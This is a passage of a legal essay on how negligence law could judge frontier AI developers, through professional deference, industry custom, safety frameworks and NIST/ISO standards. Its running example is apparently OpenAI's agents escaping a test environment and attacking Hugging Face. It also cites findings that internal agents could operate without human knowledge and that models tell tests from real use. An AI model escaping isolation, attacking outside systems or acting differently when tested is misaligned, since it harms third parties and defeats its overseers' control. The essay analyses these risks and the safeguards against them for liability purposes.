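He did, however, cite an earlier case from Hong Kong, where almost all solicitors completed property sales in a way that exposed their clients to an obvious and avoidable risk of fraud. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, found a firm negligent for following that practice. The ophthalmologists in *Helling* would probably have fared better before an English judge, because they had a reason for not testing younger patients and figures to support it.

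*Bolam* may be more useful to AI engineers than the American rule, because English courts have applied it to other skilled occupations as well as medicine. An engineer would still have to find a "responsible body" of opinion in support. Only a few companies train frontier models, so that body might consist largely of the defendant's colleagues and engineers at rival firms. A judge applying *Bolitho* could also ask whether its members had weighed the risk. An expert who called it proper to run hacking agents in a weakly isolated test environment would have to explain why.

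### Could AI engineers claim the same treatment?

Volkswagen made a version of this argument in an Arizona case, saying that car designers should be judged like doctors and lawyers, so Julie Kennon's side should have produced an expert to say what a reasonable designer would have done in the late 1950s. Julie was eleven months old in 1970, when a 1958 Beetle overturned with her in the front passenger seat. The battery, inside the passenger compartment, broke and dripped sulphuric acid on her for seven hours before her mother could get them both out. A jury awarded $1.5 million.

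In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Rossell v. Volkswagen of America* (1985), Justice Feldman refused to let carmakers set their own standard. He wrote that a group may do so only when its nature and its special relationship with its clients assure society that it will set the standard "with primary regard to protection of the public" and not to profit. Market pressures prevent carmakers from giving that assurance. The plaintiff's experts had shown a foreseeable danger and a practicable alternative, and that was enough. Most cars of the period had the battery outside the passenger compartment, including the Karmann Ghia, which Volkswagen built on the same chassis as the car in the case.

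An AI company would have trouble distinguishing itself from Volkswagen. It sells a mass-market product under heavy competition, and most of its users never deal with an engineer. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but that does not free them from competition or give an outside body the power to bar their engineers from the work. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* also reports that American courts have almost universally rejected claims of software malpractice, which try to treat computing as a profession.

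Bryan Choi has nevertheless argued for applying malpractice law to conventional software developers, and he relies less on trust than Feldman did. He argues that courts need a professional standard when a service is essential, the possible harm is severe and nobody can define a single duty of care. Software development meets the last condition because its experts disagree so much about method. Under a standard based on custom, developers could follow different methods but would still be liable if they fell below minimum competence.

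AI work is a harder case. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that society does not yet depend on AI as it does on ordinary software, and that deep learning is uniform enough for experts to converge on common methods. He therefore recommends strict liability for now. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard where experts remain divided and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. More people and businesses have come to depend on AI since he wrote, which weakens his first claim and, by his own reasoning, would favour moving away from strict liability.

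In his essay on negligence the same year, Choi was more supportive of treating AI developers as professionals and called customary care arguably the better fit for AI, because practices are changing so fast. Experts would still have to testify in open court about what the custom is, and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, which he would like someone to list. If engineers were treated as professionals, a business that lost only money through their bad work might be able to sue, because the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not apply to malpractice. Engineers would probably need malpractice insurance, which does not yet exist for AI work.

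Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, would first make AI engineering a profession. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that only licensed engineers may build commercial AI products. They would need standardised training and proof of competence, would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihoods for falling below a minimum standard of care. One of her examples is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, but a review of 62 tools that used chest scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course found none fit for clinical use. Choi doubts that AI has enough agreed standards to support a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that engineers need a profession because they lack those standards, and that its institutions would make them develop some.

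Her reply is a good argument for founding a profession, but it does not help a developer that wants professional deference now. Under the traditional rule, a jury that cannot judge a treatment can at least compare it with what other doctors do. It would have much less to compare an AI engineer's choices with. Hurwitz and Lu observe that written AI standards are appearing before stable engineering norms exist, when usually the norms come first. If a court deferred to whatever each group of engineers thought sensible, a defendant could nearly always find support for its choices.

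Choi does not think a profession must be licensed, and English law does not require it. But without a licence or some equivalent, a court has little assurance that engineers are competent or that anyone will discipline them. They also work for employers who decide when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. In an interview with Fordham University, Sharma said that engineers who could be sued for malpractice would have more power to refuse their employers' demands. That might be true if employers could not give the job to someone unlicensed instead.

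Deferring to a profession's own standard is harder to justify when the victims are strangers. A doctor examines the patient, explains the treatment and is supposed to act for that patient alone, whereas OpenAI's engineers had no such relationship with Hugging Face. Sharma would have engineers owe a duty to the public, as accountants do to people who rely on a company's accounts. That duty would answer Feldman's objection if licensing boards enforced it against engineers whose employers profited from the risk. Until then, an AI developer that asks for professional deference wants a privilege that nearly half the states have taken away from doctors, even though doctors are licensed and have a direct relationship with their patients.

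## Do frontier AI developers have a common practice yet?

Frontier AI developers have the beginnings of a common practice. The leading American companies all test new models for dangerous capabilities and publish results, and a court could probably treat that as a custom. A common practice would be harder to prove for outside review or for protecting models against theft, and hardest for monitoring AI agents inside the company, where Hugging Face would most like to find one.

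### What a party has to prove

Whichever side relies on a custom has to prove it, usually through an expert who knows the trade. The expert must describe what companies actually do rather than what they should do. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California case in which the plaintiff lost without a trial after an expert offered only a personal opinion that standards should be higher.

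The practice must be definite enough for a jury to tell who followed it. In *Lopez v. Three Rivers Electric Co-op* (2000), Missouri's highest court refused to let a jury consider punitive damages against a power company that had left its lines unmarked, partly because the evidence of an industry standard was not clear and specific. By that measure, "responsible developers test their models" is too vague. It might be definite enough to claim that, before releasing a model, developers test whether a version trained not to refuse can break into a computer network.

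A custom also has to be widespread, though not universal. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court pointed to doubts about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard represented a broad cross-section of its industry. The same doubt arises in AI because nobody has settled which companies belong to the trade. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, only five of which have published a framework. Of the sixteen companies on the two lists combined, twelve have frameworks. A plaintiff trying to prove a demanding custom would define the trade as the few American companies with the most capable models. The defendant might want to include DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no frameworks.

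The defendant must also have known of the practice, or had a fair chance to learn of it, before the accident. Mississippi's highest court held in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. A developer could make a similar argument about a practice that its rivals had kept secret or had adopted only a few months before the accident.

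The practice must also address the risk that caused the harm. Most of the frameworks treat cyberattacks as something a malicious person might carry out with a model's help. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that a custom of guarding against malicious users is irrelevant to the case. Only three of the twelve frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk, although Magic's covers models that copy themselves and Microsoft's covers advanced autonomy.

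### What the safety frameworks have in common

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for severe risks, had twelve frameworks to compare. The December edition of its comparison covers the same twelve companies. The table shows how many frameworks contained each element.

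| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
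| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

These numbers make the industry look more uniform than it is, because METR records whether a framework contains an element, not how demanding that element is. xAI is among the nine companies with capability thresholds, although it says it "may utilize" them. The number of companies whose frameworks cover the timing of tests stayed at nine, but Meta joined that group and xAI left it.

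The companies come closest to agreement on biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and G42 all have a threshold that depends on whether a model could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. A plaintiff's expert could argue that this shows a fairly definite custom of checking, before release, whether a model gives a novice this kind of help. The defendant could reply that the companies measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023. A jury might give that difference little weight if the defendant had run no test.

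### What developers have shown they do

A framework is evidence of what a company planned. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources cautions in *Second key update* (2025) that implementation "can be mixed". Even if a company follows its framework, the precautions may not work. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain.

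The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence of actual practice at nine companies up to June 2026 and gave it to a panel of seven experts. It relied mainly on what the companies publish and on a survey that five of them answered, and it had to assume that official reports were truthful. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the parties could demand internal records and question the people who ran the tests.

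The evidence of a common practice is strongest for dangerous-capability testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all reported testing whether their flagship models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Institute found no comparable risk assessments for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai. Z.ai published a score for finding flaws in real software, but presented it as a measure of ability and not as part of a safety decision.

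Even among the five, the tests for hacking ability varied a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated networks, and Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 try to exploit the Firefox browser, while xAI reported results on two existing benchmarks. The companies' conclusions are also hard to compare. OpenAI put its model in its "High" category, Google DeepMind's model crossed an alert threshold but not the critical level above it, Meta called the risk moderate, and xAI assigned no level. These companies therefore customarily test for hacking ability, but they share no particular test and no rule about what to do after a worrying result.

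A developer may also learn very little from following the custom. Anthropic reported that the latest models could solve nearly all the standard hacking challenges, and Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of one set at the first attempt. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the report's finding that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave afterwards. A developer that ran last year's tests because its rivals did could prove that it followed custom and still have had no good reason to think its model safe.

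None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much the flagship models in the Index improve people's ability to cause harm. Evidence of custom would therefore favour a defendant that had skipped such a trial. The plaintiff would have to argue, as Hand did about radios, that the whole industry had lagged. That argument would need evidence of what a trial costs and what it would have revealed.

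Outside testing before release is fairly common among leading developers. OpenAI gave US and British government institutes access to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had the British institute test whether Opus 4.7 could attack a simulated corporate network. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A plaintiff could probably persuade a jury that leading developers ordinarily let outsiders test a new model.

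A custom of independent review would be much harder to prove. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company has independent experts check its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. Critics could question tests that a defendant paid for, though payment doesn't make a test worthless, since companies also pay their financial auditors.

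OpenAI also told the Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Any custom of outside testing therefore concerns public release, and would be little help to someone harmed by a model before then.

The security of model weights has the opposite problem, because companies have written a lot about it but rarely disclose what they do. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover protecting weights, more than have capability thresholds, but the Institute couldn't assess companies' practices from what they disclose. A plaintiff would have to subpoena the defendant's rivals for that information, and they would resist handing over details that might help a thief. DeepSeek and Mistral have also released the weights of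 many models for anyone to download, so protecting weights is not an industry-wide practice.

Monitoring models inside the company is the least settled of these practices and is not among METR's nine elements. Google DeepMind has added internal use to its framework, and METR has tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, so Hugging Face could point to what at least one rival was doing. But the Institute's reviewers found that companies generally don't examine the risks of internal use enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without human knowledge.

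Hugging Face could cite a rival's monitoring system as evidence that monitoring was feasible. It would have more trouble proving that OpenAI had departed from custom, and OpenAI could repeat its spokesperson's point that every major lab faces the same challenge.

### A custom without much experience behind it

Even a well-proved custom may deserve less weight in AI than in an older industry. Hurwitz and Lu argue that standards usually come late in a technology's development. American railroads had decades of accidents and lawsuits before their trade association's standards for brakes and couplers became part of federal regulation. Carmakers argued for years that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary. In both industries, accidents exposed weaknesses, companies changed their methods, and courts could then draw on that experience.

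The usual reason for respecting custom is that it records what many people have learned over time. Hurwitz and Lu think this reason is weaker in AI, where governments and companies are writing standards before much of that experience exists. If five developers run the same test, all five may have found it useful, or one may have published it first and the others copied it.

They compare AI with medical X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen first demonstrated the technique in 1895, but cautious doctors thought it was almost a toy and were slow to adopt it. Courts accepted it sooner, and from 1897 judges began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in malpractice cases because a picture made it easier for a jury to judge a badly set bone. Advisers then told surgeons to X-ray all difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves. X-rays became standard practice partly because they were useful in court.

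The comparison suggests that lawsuits can create a custom before a profession has decided for itself what is good practice. AI developers have a similar incentive to run tests that produce a clear written record, even if other tests would reveal more about a model. But X-rays also showed surgeons where the fracture was. It is much less certain that a hacking benchmark is as useful for predicting how an agent will behave outside the test.

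Hurwitz and Lu wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, and the industry has had more accidents to learn from since then. If developers now change how they isolate and monitor their agents, and the new methods prevent escapes, a custom based on those methods would deserve more respect than one developers copied from each other's policies in 2025.

### How a handful of firms can set a custom

Fear of liability can raise the customary level of care. James Gibson, a law professor at the University of Richmond, described the process in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (2008). A doctor who isn't sure how much care the law requires may order an extra test to be safe. The patient or an insurer pays for the test, while a lawsuit could be very expensive for the doctor. Once most doctors do the same, courts treat the test as ordinary care, and a doctor who leaves it out risks liability.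 The most cautious doctors then add another test. The standard rises without any judge or legislature deciding that it should, and some of the extra care may not be worth its cost.

This ratchet is probably weaker for AI developers. They pay for their own safeguards and may lose customers if a safeguard delays a release or makes a model refuse too often. They also know that custom isn't conclusive in an ordinary negligence case, and they have faced few verdicts so far. Gibson's account fits cheap precautions best, such as another benchmark or a longer safety report. It gives less reason to expect companies to delay a profitable model for fear of lawsuits.

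In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that relying on custom penalises companies that try something new and favours those that copy conventional technology. If a conventional precaution fails, the company can defend itself by showing that others use it too. An innovator has no such defence, and the plaintiff can argue that the usual method would have prevented the accident.

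Suppose the usual system for monitoring AI agents misses ten dangerous actions out of every thousand. A developer invents a system that misses only six, four of which the old system would also have missed and two of which it would have caught. The new system prevents six accidents and causes two, which is clearly an improvement. But the two victims can sue and show that the customary system would have protected them, while the six people who escaped harm will never appear in court and probably don't know they were in danger.

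Under the modern rule in section 13 of the Restatement, a departure from custom counts against a defendant only if it increases risk, so the innovating developer could present evidence that its system reduced risk overall. It would still have to persuade a jury that had just heard from a victim. Parchomovsky and Stein's argument is therefore a good reason for judges to admit evidence about a new method's whole record, but a weaker reason to ignore custom altogether. If judges ignored custom, a developer that had simply left out a safeguard could describe the omission as innovation.

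The opposite danger is that companies settle on too little. One owner's decision hardly changed what was customary among hundreds of tug owners, but with only five frontier developers, each decision changes the share following a practice by 20 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers' frameworks tend to relax strict precautions when competitors don't take similar ones, and warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. One company could drop a costly safeguard, the next could drop it because the first had, and eventually every company could tell a jury that nobody in the industry used it. Under Hand's rule, that argument would not be a complete defence, but the plaintiff could no longer point to a company using the safeguard, which is the easiest way to prove that it was practical.

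The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make industry custom stricter or more lax. Hurwitz and Lu note that its top priority is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. If the Forum published a specific method for isolating agents during tests, a plaintiff could point to a definite practice and would have good evidence that the members knew about it. Companies could also learn from each other's near misses without waiting for a lawsuit. But members have an interest in recommending what they already do, and a recommendation doesn't prove that any of them follows it. A developer outside the Forum could also question whether those who wrote the recommendation represented the trade, as the court did with the committee in *Fayerweather*.

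### Five developers and one safeguard

Suppose the industry consists of five companies, A to E, and one of E's agents escapes during a test and damages a stranger's computers. An automatic cut-off, which costs $2 million a year, would have disconnected the test machines when the agent first tried to reach an outside address. Without the cut-off, each company has a 1 per cent chance each year of an escape that does $500 million of damage. The cut-off halves that chance, so it prevents $2.5 million of expected damage a year, slightly more than it costs.

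If A, B and C use the cut-off and D and E do not, the plaintiff can argue that E departed from custom. The plaintiff doesn't need D to have used it too. Three companies in the same business found the cut-off affordable and kept doing useful tests with it, so E can't easily claim that it was impractical. If the three described it publicly, E can't easily claim ignorance either.

E would first dispute that the three companies share a practice. Perhaps A cuts the connection automatically, B only alerts an engineer, and C reviews the records once a week. Then only A uses the precaution that would have stopped this agent. E could also argue that the others kept their systems secret, or that they test agents on tasks that never need an outside connection, while E's tests need one. If these arguments fail, the jury still has to decide whether leaving out the cut-off was unreasonable. E might persuade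 the jury that false alarms would have ruined so many tests that the cut-off's real cost was $4 million a year.

Now suppose that only A uses the cut-off. The plaintiff can no longer argue that E departed from custom, and E can offer the other three companies' practice as evidence that it took reasonable care. A jury may be reluctant to call four out of five developers negligent. E will also argue that A was running an experiment and that, as in *Trimarco*, one company's choice does not set a standard for the rest.

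The plaintiff can still use A's experience to prove that the device works and what it costs. The comparison of $2.5 million with $2 million doesn't depend on how many companies have bought the device. The plaintiff could also ask whether B, C and D ever considered it. If they tested it and rejected it because of false alarms, their decision is useful evidence for E. If they never considered it, the jury can learn very little from their inaction about whether the device was worth having. Emails and test records from those companies could matter more than the four-to-one count.

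If B and C installed the cut-off a month after the accident, the plaintiff could not use that to prove what was customary on the day the agent escaped. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008) a federal appeals court allowed an expert to rely on a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible earlier. The plaintiff could make a similar argument if the technology B and C installed had already been available to E.

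## How much do NIST, ISO and other technical standards count in court?

American courts usually treat a technical standard the way they treat custom, as evidence that doesn't settle the case. The leading AI standards will probably count for less than an electrical code, because they describe how a company should manage risk without stating how safe its models must be.

### What NIST and ISO ask of developers

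NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary. NIST spent 18 months developing it with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, government and civil society. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (work out what a system will do and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). These break down into 72 more specific outcomes. One is that the organisation has a working way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Another is that it regularly evaluates a system's safety and shows that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance.

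The organisation chooses that tolerance. Suppose one developer accepts one escape in every 1,000 tests of its agents and another accepts one in ten. If each measures its escape rate, stays within its own limit and records the decision, both have followed the framework, though the second developer's agents may escape a hundred times as often. The closest thing to a fixed limit is advice to stop development or deployment while a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring.

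NIST added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to intellectual property, and suggests about 200 actions. One is to devise a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk, though a developer could write such a plan and never use it. On cybersecurity, the Profile deals mainly with people who hack with a model's help and people who attack the model itself, so it offers little on agents that break out of a test.

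ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system". To comply, a company's leaders must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit their own work and correct failures. Unlike NIST's framework, it allows an outside auditor to certify compliance, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not guarantee that any particular model is safe.

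NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions could matter in a discrimination case but would hardly affect one about escaped AI agents. In April 2026 NIST also outlined a profile for critical infrastructure, which will guide infrastructure operators, not the companies that train models.

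### What a process standard can prove

A plaintiff can show fairly easily that a developer skipped a process, because the records will be missing. Showing that the developer followed the process badly is much harder. If OpenAI had no way to shut down agents that left its test environment, Hugging Face could point to a clear departure from NIST's framework. But if shutting them down took two days, a jury could not use the framework to decide whether that was too slow, because it sets no deadline.

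The plaintiff also has to connect the missing process to the harm. Skipping a risk assessment doesn't directly let an agent escape, so Hugging Face would have to prove what the assessment would have revealed, what a reasonable developer would have done about it, and that this would have stopped the attack. The argument is much shorter when an electrical code requires a line to hang at a certain height, because the low line itself causes the accident.

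Process standards are more useful to a defendant that kept good records, because it can show who considered the risk, what they tested and why they went ahead. But Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to reply that the process missed the danger that mattered, as when a company with a full governance programme has no procedure for a teenager who talks to its companion chatbot about self-harm. The records may also help the plaintiff. If a developer predicted an escape in its risk assessment and changed nothing, the assessment proves that it knew of the risk.

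### How 107 courts used standards

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for reported decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", or that named standards bodies alongside terms from negligence and product law. They read the results and kept 107 cases that substantively discussed how a standard bore on the decision. From these cases, they found that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. The outcome of a case depended more on what a party was using the standard to prove, and on whether the standard addressed that defendant and that risk.

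Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to draft part of the article. After reviewing the cases and outlining the analysis, they gave the model their material, asked it to find further patterns and had it write a first draft of the two parts that survey the cases and apply the results to AI. They then revised the draft. During the process they asked the model whether it was making anything up and told it to look for a false citation, but at least one error got into print. A footnote merges two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana Companies* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe Manufacturing*, into one that doesn't exist.

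Lawyers should therefore read the opinion in any individual case before relying on the article's description of it. The general finding is safer to rely on because it matches section 13 of the Restatement and what judges write in their opinions. Hurwitz and Lu present the cases as a guide to recurring questions, not a representative sample, so "almost never" isn't a measured percentage.

### A sailboat and a 28-foot power line

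Even a standard with numerical requirements can leave much to dispute. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Company* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2022), a sailor named Michael Saunders had been severely burned in 2017 when his 30-foot mast hit a 46,000-volt line on a side channel of the Grand River. The line hung about 28 feet above the water. Consumers Energy had built it in 1940 and put up no warning signs.

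The 1977 edition of the National Electrical Safety Code, an industry standard, required much more clearance over water "suitable for sailing" but did not define the phrase. Saunders's engineer thought the channel was suitable and calculated a minimum of 41.3 feet, while the company's expert thought it was not and calculated slightly over 17. Judge Maloney, sitting without a jury, believed the engineer, who had visited the channel and watched boats using it. The company's expert had relied on the channel's narrowness and a historic depth of one foot, although Saunders's boat needed nearly three feet of water and had got through. Maloney found that the code required at least 40 feet.

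He also looked at the company's records. The 1977 code exempted older lines that complied with earlier editions, but Consumers Energy had no documents showing that it had considered the code between 1940 and 1977. Maloney called this "peculiar" and thought a prudent company would have brought the line up to the new requirements. A developer that claims to have followed NIST's framework but cannot produce its risk assessments may get a similar reaction from a court, especially since the framework mostly requires assessment and documentation.

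Even so, Maloney treated breach of the code as "mere evidence" of negligence. He cited an earlier Michigan case, *Schultz v. Consumers Power*, in which the same company had exceeded the code's clearance requirement five-fold and still could not rely on compliance as a complete defence. The line's height had a stronger legal effect under a federal statute that prohibited obstructions over navigable water without a permit. Maloney held that Consumers Energy had violated that statute and was liable for negligence per se as well as ordinary negligence.

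Judge Royal of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia took the same approach to international standards in *Bhoodai v. Garant-Maschinenhandel GmbH et al* (2022), a dispute over an allegedly defective machine. He refused to decide the case without a trial. Hurwitz and Lu report that he considered ISO's standards trustworthy because of how ISO develops them, and let the jury consider them on both due care and defective design. But he would not instruct the jury that violating them was automatically a breach. A plaintiff with proof that a developer ignored ISO/IEC 42001 could cite *Bhoodai* to get that proof before a jury, which would decide how much it mattered.

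### Dates and committees

A later standard's value to a plaintiff depends on what the plaintiff uses it to prove. In *Sappington*, a case about a scissor lift that tipped over, the later standard's stability requirements helped to show that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane*, the later standard could not prove earlier knowledge. Suppose that in 2027 NIST publishes a method for isolating AI agents. Hugging Face could use it as evidence that OpenAI could have isolated its agents in July 2026, if the necessary technology already existed then. But the publication alone would not prove that OpenAI should have known the method at that time.

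NIST's existing documents don't have this problem. Both came out at least two years before the attack, so OpenAI could hardly say it had no chance to read them. Even if the revised framework appears before a trial, the 2023 version will be better evidence of what a careful developer would have consulted at the time. In *Saunders*, the experts argued over editions from several decades, and the company's expert weakened his evidence by analysing only the 1961 and 2017 editions.

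The court in *Fayerweather* doubted that the committee behind a standard represented its industry. That objection would be hard to make about NIST's framework, which had contributions from 240 organisations and went through several rounds of public comment. Such broad participation probably has a drawback, though, because that many organisations can more easily agree that a company should measure its risks than on how much risk is too much.

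### Standards and expert witnesses

Juries usually learn about a standard from an expert witness. In federal court, the judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and Hurwitz and Lu found that many disputes over standards take place at this stage. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a judge excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them. An expert who said only that OpenAI "failed to follow NIST" would run the same risk. The expert would be safer naming a specific outcome in the framework, showing from OpenAI's records that the company had not achieved it, and explaining how that led to the attack.

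Experts don't have to cite a standard. In *Mustafa v. Halkin Tool* (2007), the court held that an expert's failure to cite one did not make his opinion unreliable. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), the court let an expert rely on an equivalent standard because none addressed the exact issue. The other side could challenge the comparison before the jury.

Borrowing standards from computer security may be the most promising approach for Hugging Face. No AI standard specifies how to isolate an agent, but security researchers have run dangerous software on isolated machines for decades, and an expert could explain which precautions they consider basic. OpenAI would reply that ordinary malware doesn't discover new flaws in the system isolating it. The distinction is fair, but it suggests that the agents needed stronger isolation than malware does, so it would not help OpenAI much if its isolation was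 weaker.

A standard must also apply to the kind of defendant being sued. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a judge rejected an expert's use of workplace safety rules against a manufacturer because the rules were written for employers, but accepted his analysis under an engineering standard. NIST's AI framework is written for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it is relevant to nearly every defendant, but it is not very specific about any of them.

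### When judges keep standards from the jury

The judge in *Benavides v. Tesla* let Tesla cite an engineering standard in its defense, but the company still lost the case. The lawsuit arose from a fatal crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla wanted to use the standard, SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels, to show that Autopilot was at level 2, where a human driver must supervise the car throughout. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial, but Hurwitz and Lu recount that she saw no undue prejudice. In August 2025, the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

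J3016 is a classification, so it could help Tesla explain what the driver was supposed to do but could not show that the car was safe when the driver did something else. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. An AI developer that cites its compliance with NIST's framework could win the same ruling, but the jury could still give more weight to what its product did.

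In product cases, some states exclude evidence of compliance with standards altogether. Michael Sullivan fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold and sued its makers in Pennsylvania for defective design. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the state's highest court ruled that the makers could not tell the jury that the scaffold met federal and industry standards. A design-defect claim in Pennsylvania is a form of strict liability, in which the jury weighs the product's risks against its usefulness and the maker's care is irrelevant. The court wrote that compliance evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and turns attention to the maker's conduct and the opinion of the body that issued the standard.

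California allows evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose. William Kim lost control of his Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road and argued that the truck was defective because stability control was optional. Toyota pointed out that its competitors did not fit it as standard on pickups either. The California Supreme Court ruled against Kim in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018). It held that a jury may use industry custom to judge whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost, but not to excuse the maker because it was careful.

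The Pennsylvania court's objection is strongest against process standards. A scaffold that meets a strength requirement at least has a certain strength, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes no feature of a model. Even in California, a developer would find it hard to explain what the certificate shows about the cost of a safer design. If courts come to treat AI models as products, compliance records may help developers mainly against negligence claims. A plaintiff in Pennsylvania could then keep those records from the jury by relying only on strict liability.

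### An English case where following the code was enough

English courts have let employers rely on an official code even though it failed to protect some workers. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), knitting factory workers claimed that years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels had damaged their hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. Noise at 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of noise at 85. Regulations requiring employers to act from 85 decibels took effect only in 1990.

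The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s. Lord Dyson, in the majority, wrote that following an official code is often, but not always, a defence to negligence. The defence may fail if lobbying has weakened the code, if everyone involved has become apathetic about the risk, or if the code has fallen behind science and technology. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr stressed that noise below 90 decibels was already known to harm some people, and did not think employers could rely on the code alone. The dissenters also read a separate statutory duty to keep workplaces safe more strictly than the majority did.

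An AI developer would have trouble using *Baker*. The employers in that case could measure the noise in their factories against an official limit, whereas a developer that stayed within its risk tolerance under NIST's framework would be relying on a limit it had chosen itself. Lord Dyson's exception for outdated codes is also a serious problem for developers, because a framework from 2023 predates most of the AI agents now in use. Since *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), English courts have also expected an employer that knows more than others about a risk to take more than the usual precautions, and frontier developers usually know more about their unreleased models than any standards body does.

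### Does NIST's framework already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, claim to show that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". They argue that American courts judge conduct by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so a framework such as NIST's can matter even without regulation.

Their main support is a short summary of *The T.J. Hooper*, which doesn't support so strong a claim. No standards body had told tugs to carry radios. Judge Learned Hand held that a court may demand more than a trade's usual practice. By that reasoning, a court can also demand more than NIST recommends, or decide that one of its recommendations was unnecessary in the circumstances. *Saunders* and *Bhoodai* would have supported the claim better, because both courts gave real weight to voluntary standards, though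 they declined to treat them as binding.

The claim is therefore right only if "legal force" means that the framework can be used as evidence. Kierans and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "potential legal weight" in their next sentence. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) makes a similar prediction from a litigator's point of view. Och expects courts to piece together reasonable care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, and expects defendants to argue that no settled standard existed when they acted. Legislatures can give the framework more force by rewarding companies that comply with it, but common-law negligence doesn't do so by itself.

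Even if the NIST framework counts only as evidence, ignoring it can cost a developer money. A developer that never assessed the risk of its agents escaping would have to explain to a jury why it disregarded free government guidance that hundreds of organisations had helped to write, and many would rather settle. Kierans and colleagues want NIST to add detailed templates to the framework, and a requirement that companies document how they trade off risk against other goals and why. Hugging Face's lawyers could then find out more easily why OpenAI had accepted a particular risk of escape, but the jury would still have to decide whether that risk was too high.

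## Can a developer's own safety policy be used to prove negligence?

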